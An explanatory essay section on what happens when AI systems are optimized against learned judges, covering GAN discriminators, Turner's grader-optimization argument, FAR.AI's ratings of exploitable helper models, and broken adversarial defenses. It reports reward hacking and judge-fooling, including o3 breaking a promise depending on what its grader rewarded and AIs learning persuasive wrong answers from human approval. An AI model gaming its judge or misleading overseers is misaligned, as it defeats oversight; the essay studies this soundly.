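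One reader replied with a picture. The portraits came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a discriminator trained to distinguish generated images from photographs. The generator turns a list of normally distributed random numbers, z, into an image. Each number's most probable value is zero, and the StyleGAN2-ADA generator turns a list of zeros into a normal face.

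But this picks out a typical face, and Soares had asked for the highest-scoring one. As another reader pointed out, someone who wants an excellent essay has no use for the most probable essay, which would be a single word. The face may not even be the most probable image. If each z gives a different image x = h(z), the image's probability density is

p(x) = p(z) / |det ∂h/∂z|

which also depends on how much the generator stretches the space around z. With a single number and x = eᶻ, for example, the likeliest z is 0, which gives x = 1, but the density of x peaks at about 0.37.

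Soares's challenge applies more naturally to the discriminator. An ideal one would give image x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) / [p_real(x) + p_gen(x)]

where p_real and p_gen are the image's densities among photographs and among the generator's outputs. An image ten times as common among photographs scores 10/11, or 0.91, however rare it is in both. Even an ideal discriminator's favorite need not be a typical face, and training does nothing to control the scores of images that appear in neither set. Real discriminators also have biases within ordinary portraits. Researchers who examined one found that it gave systematically lower realism scores to Black men, and to men with long hair than to men with short hair. Checking generated portraits for missing noses would not reveal that.

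### Whether anyone would run that search

Defenders of Grace's analogy answered that nobody makes faces by freezing a discriminator and searching for its maximum. They argued that larger diffusion models make more realistic images, and that bizarre ones appear only when someone steers the model too strongly.

One defender extended this to planning. An AI could generate plans the way a diffusion model generates pictures, with a learned model of the world keeping them realistic and a learned judge steering them toward a goal. Steering too hard would produce an unrealistic plan, which would fail harmlessly. The danger would be a realistic plan for the wrong thing, as if an image model were asked for a happy child and produced a lifelike picture of a corpse. Developers could guard against that by improving the judge along with the planner.

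Ege Erdil, who debated Grace's essay with Ronny Fernandez in a published conversation, replied that people avoid the search because they know it would fail, and that this shows the danger of connecting a powerful optimizer to a model that is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Sampling avoids the danger by staying close to the data. But an AI that only imitated what people would do, though it might work faster than they do, would repeat their mistakes and never find a plan no person would have thought of.

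Erdil also objected that faces are a low-stakes task. He guessed that one or two in a million generated faces would look very unrealistic. Nobody minds, and the developers can learn from each failure what to fix. At the same rate, an AI making ten million important decisions would get 10 to 20 of them badly wrong, and a low average error rate doesn't limit the damage any one of them could do. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but he didn't think this argument justified the optimism.

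Developers now routinely optimize both image generators and language models against frozen judges, which supports Erdil's view that people would run the search. Diffusion models are also vulnerable to overoptimization. Those trained this way have drifted in style and lost variety, and strong classifier-free guidance oversaturates colors even without a separate judge. Improving the judge during optimization helps, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiment some overoptimization remained after four rounds of retraining.

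The evidence on Soares's own test is more mixed. Ascent on raw pixels usually fails it, but Fort and Whitaker got readable pictures from a frozen CLIP by building the image from layers at different resolutions, so optimizing against a learned score doesn't have to produce nonsense. Their result doesn't show that CLIP's highest-scoring image is readable, though, because they stop the search after 100 steps and don't claim to have reached the maximum. A search over plans could perhaps be kept among sensible ones in a similar way, but the layers exploit a known structure in photographs, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for plans.

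### Agents that aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that the danger of such searches is a reason not to build an agent whose goal is to find the plan that a judge, or "grader", rates highest.

In Turner's parable, one boy wants to work hard and behave well, while another wants to do whatever his mother would rate most highly. At first they act alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans involving the teacher get slightly better ratings. Later he looks for arguments persuasive enough to overwhelm her judgment altogether. The first boy has no reason to look for any of this. The argument behind the parable has four steps:

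1. An agent that wants a high grade counts a plan that fools the judge as a success.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Ten options at each of 20 steps already give 10²⁰ plans.
3. Some of those plans will fool any judge that people could realistically build.
4. A capable enough agent will find one.

Turner supports the third step with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of many imperfect estimates to be an overestimate. If every plan is worth 0 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated plan is overrated on average by 0.85 with 3 plans, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

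In this example the curse causes only disappointment, since the chosen plan is no worse than the others. It becomes dangerous when the judge makes its largest errors on bad plans. Turner has reason to expect such errors, because some possible plans manipulate the judge. But the size of the problem depends on the judge and can't be derived from the number of plans.

Turner instead proposes an agent that cares about the goal itself. An agent that wanted diamonds, for example, would consider a few plans for making them and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. It could still use an internal judge to compare plans, and developers could still use a judge to train it.

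Rohin Shah objected that this moves the problem into training. If an agent fools its overseers into rewarding it by putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, it may come to want pictures of diamonds, and would then pursue them as single-mindedly as Turner's second boy pursues high ratings. On this view, any strong selection can exploit errors in evaluation, whether an agent selects among plans or a training algorithm selects among behaviors. Shah also thinks an imperfect judge could be safe, as long as the agent can't find the judge's errors.

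Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect either, because an agent with slightly wrong values doesn't search for the situations where they go most wrong. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that this is enough, because people talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies even though they don't try to maximize a grade. Wei Dai also thought a competitor willing to search harder might win.

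The training experiments support Shah's point about selection, because they show that a policy can learn to fool a judge without having that as a goal. The generator that wrote "sixx ttutttas" had neither LLaVA's gradient nor any model of how LLaVA worked. In language models, exposure at the start of training was enough to predict which exploit would spread first, without any assumption about the policy's goals.

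There is also some evidence for Turner's worry about motivation. o3's willingness to break a promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. So training against judges may produce agents that aim for high grades, even if nobody sets out to design them.

### Helpers that a stronger system can fool

Many proposals for aligning a powerful AI use other learned models to train or check it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI argued that weaknesses in those models carry over to the proposals. These weaknesses can cause problems even if the powerful AI isn't hostile, because ordinary gradient descent can push it toward whatever the other models overrate. The table gives FAR.AI's ratings, which it describes as subjective.

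| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people supervise AI, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, strengthened by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
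| Tools that only audit the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In AI alignment, the dispute over faces corresponds to the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. Imitation trains a system to match a distribution, which creates little incentive to fool anyone but limits the system to about human performance.

The hope that a better judge could solve the problem predates modern image models. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and making human happiness, as recognized this way, their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that a recognizer more accurate than people would not be fooled by them.

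Later evidence counts against Hibbard's answer. The same FAR.AI article describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it 97% of the time, even though a Go program is meant to withstand opponents. The math verifier from Huang and colleagues is a closer parallel, because fine-tuning made it more accurate on a fixed test but easier to exploit in training.

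Making image classifiers more robust has also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images. One of the best defended classifiers was right on 74% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 43% after small adversarial changes, at a time when the best undefended model scored 91% on ordinary ones. In early 2023, the nonprofit FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterward, and a 35% chance of never solving it. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper systems are flawed.

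### Vision as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, one of the two developers of direct ascent synthesis, argued in 2024 that adversarial robustness in vision is a small version of alignment. People can recognize a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so they teach a machine with labeled examples, and they would have to convey their values in a similarly indirect way. The resulting image classifier agrees with human judgment on almost all images, even noisy ones, but adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern can change its answer from "tortoise" with 80% confidence to "tank" with 99.999% confidence.

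Such failures can be extremely rare yet extremely numerous. If each of an image's 150,528 values may change by up to two brightness levels up or down, the number of possible altered images has about 105,000 digits. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them fooled the classifier, random testing would never find one. But the number of images that fooled it would still have about 104,000 digits, and an optimizer could find one by following the gradient. Fort concludes that tests on fixed examples can't establish alignment, and that researchers should not expect to solve the problem for values if they can't solve it for pictures.

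Fort's own defense, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, illustrates the difficulty. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced catlike features. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, nevertheless cut the defense's accuracy under attack from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

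Zhang and colleagues got their biggest single gain on CIFAR-10 by attacking a version of the model that used a plain average in place of the elaborate rule for combining the layers' predictions. The resulting images lowered the original model's accuracy from 54% to 33%, because the rule had obscured the gradient without removing the weakness.

A model could therefore pass Soares's test and still be easy to fool, because other searches may find images that it gets badly wrong.

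The analogy between vision and alignment has limits. An attack on an image classifier usually uses the classifier's gradient and starts from a picture whose correct label is obvious. A language policy in training normally searches less effectively because it has no gradient from its judge. But most plans have no obvious correct label, so it is harder for people to notice when the policy has fooled the judge.

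### The limits of human judgment

Fernandez had thought the comparison with faces was among the strongest parts of Grace's essay. In the conversation with Erdil, he also drew the distinction that weakens it most: people can tell almost without error whether a picture looks like a human face, but they are much worse at telling whether a plan is good.

For images, human judgment comes close to being the gold standard by definition. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, in *Beyond FID*, write that people's perceptual judgments "ultimately define image realism", and use those judgments to expose blind spots in FID, the standard automatic measure. A plan's quality depends on what happens when someone carries it out. The judge's total error therefore has two parts:

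score − quality = (score − human approval) + (human approval − quality)

The second part is close to zero for the realism of a face but may be large for a plan. More labels from the same people would not reduce it, just as they would not have helped with the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Fernandez gave the example of an AI guarding a diamond. In many possible situations, the diamond is gone but everything a person can check suggests that it is still in the room.

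Whether a viewer can check a generated portrait by looking at it depends on the question. They can confirm that it looks like a person, but they can't tell whether that person exists.

Long arguments are also hard to judge because one bad step can invalidate the whole. If a reader assesses each step correctly 99.5% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through 200 steps without a mistake is only 37%. A program can check a formal proof, but few plans or policy arguments come in that form. Specialists make such mistakes too. The first version of the attack on Fort's defense had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted.

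Turner points out that people also struggle to grade plans consistently. Someone asked to rate a day of volunteering at a soup kitchen, without seeing the alternatives, may not know whether it deserves a 20 or a 0.1. Asking them to compare plans instead avoids the problem of scale, but they still have to predict what each plan would lead to.

Nobody knows how reliable human judgment would be under the kind of search used against CLIP, because no one can compute the gradient of a human brain. Fort believes that no small change to a picture of a cat could make people see a rocket, though there is some evidence that adversarial images can mislead people who see them for less than a tenth of a second. Another participant in the debate expected that an image optimized to excite a person's face-detecting circuits would look "pretty eldritch".

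An AI trained on people's approval doesn't need that gradient, because it can learn from their reactions which answers persuade them, whether or not the answers are right. AI assistants can help people catch persuasive wrong answers but, as FAR.AI notes, they offer no protection against an answer that fools both the person and the assistant.
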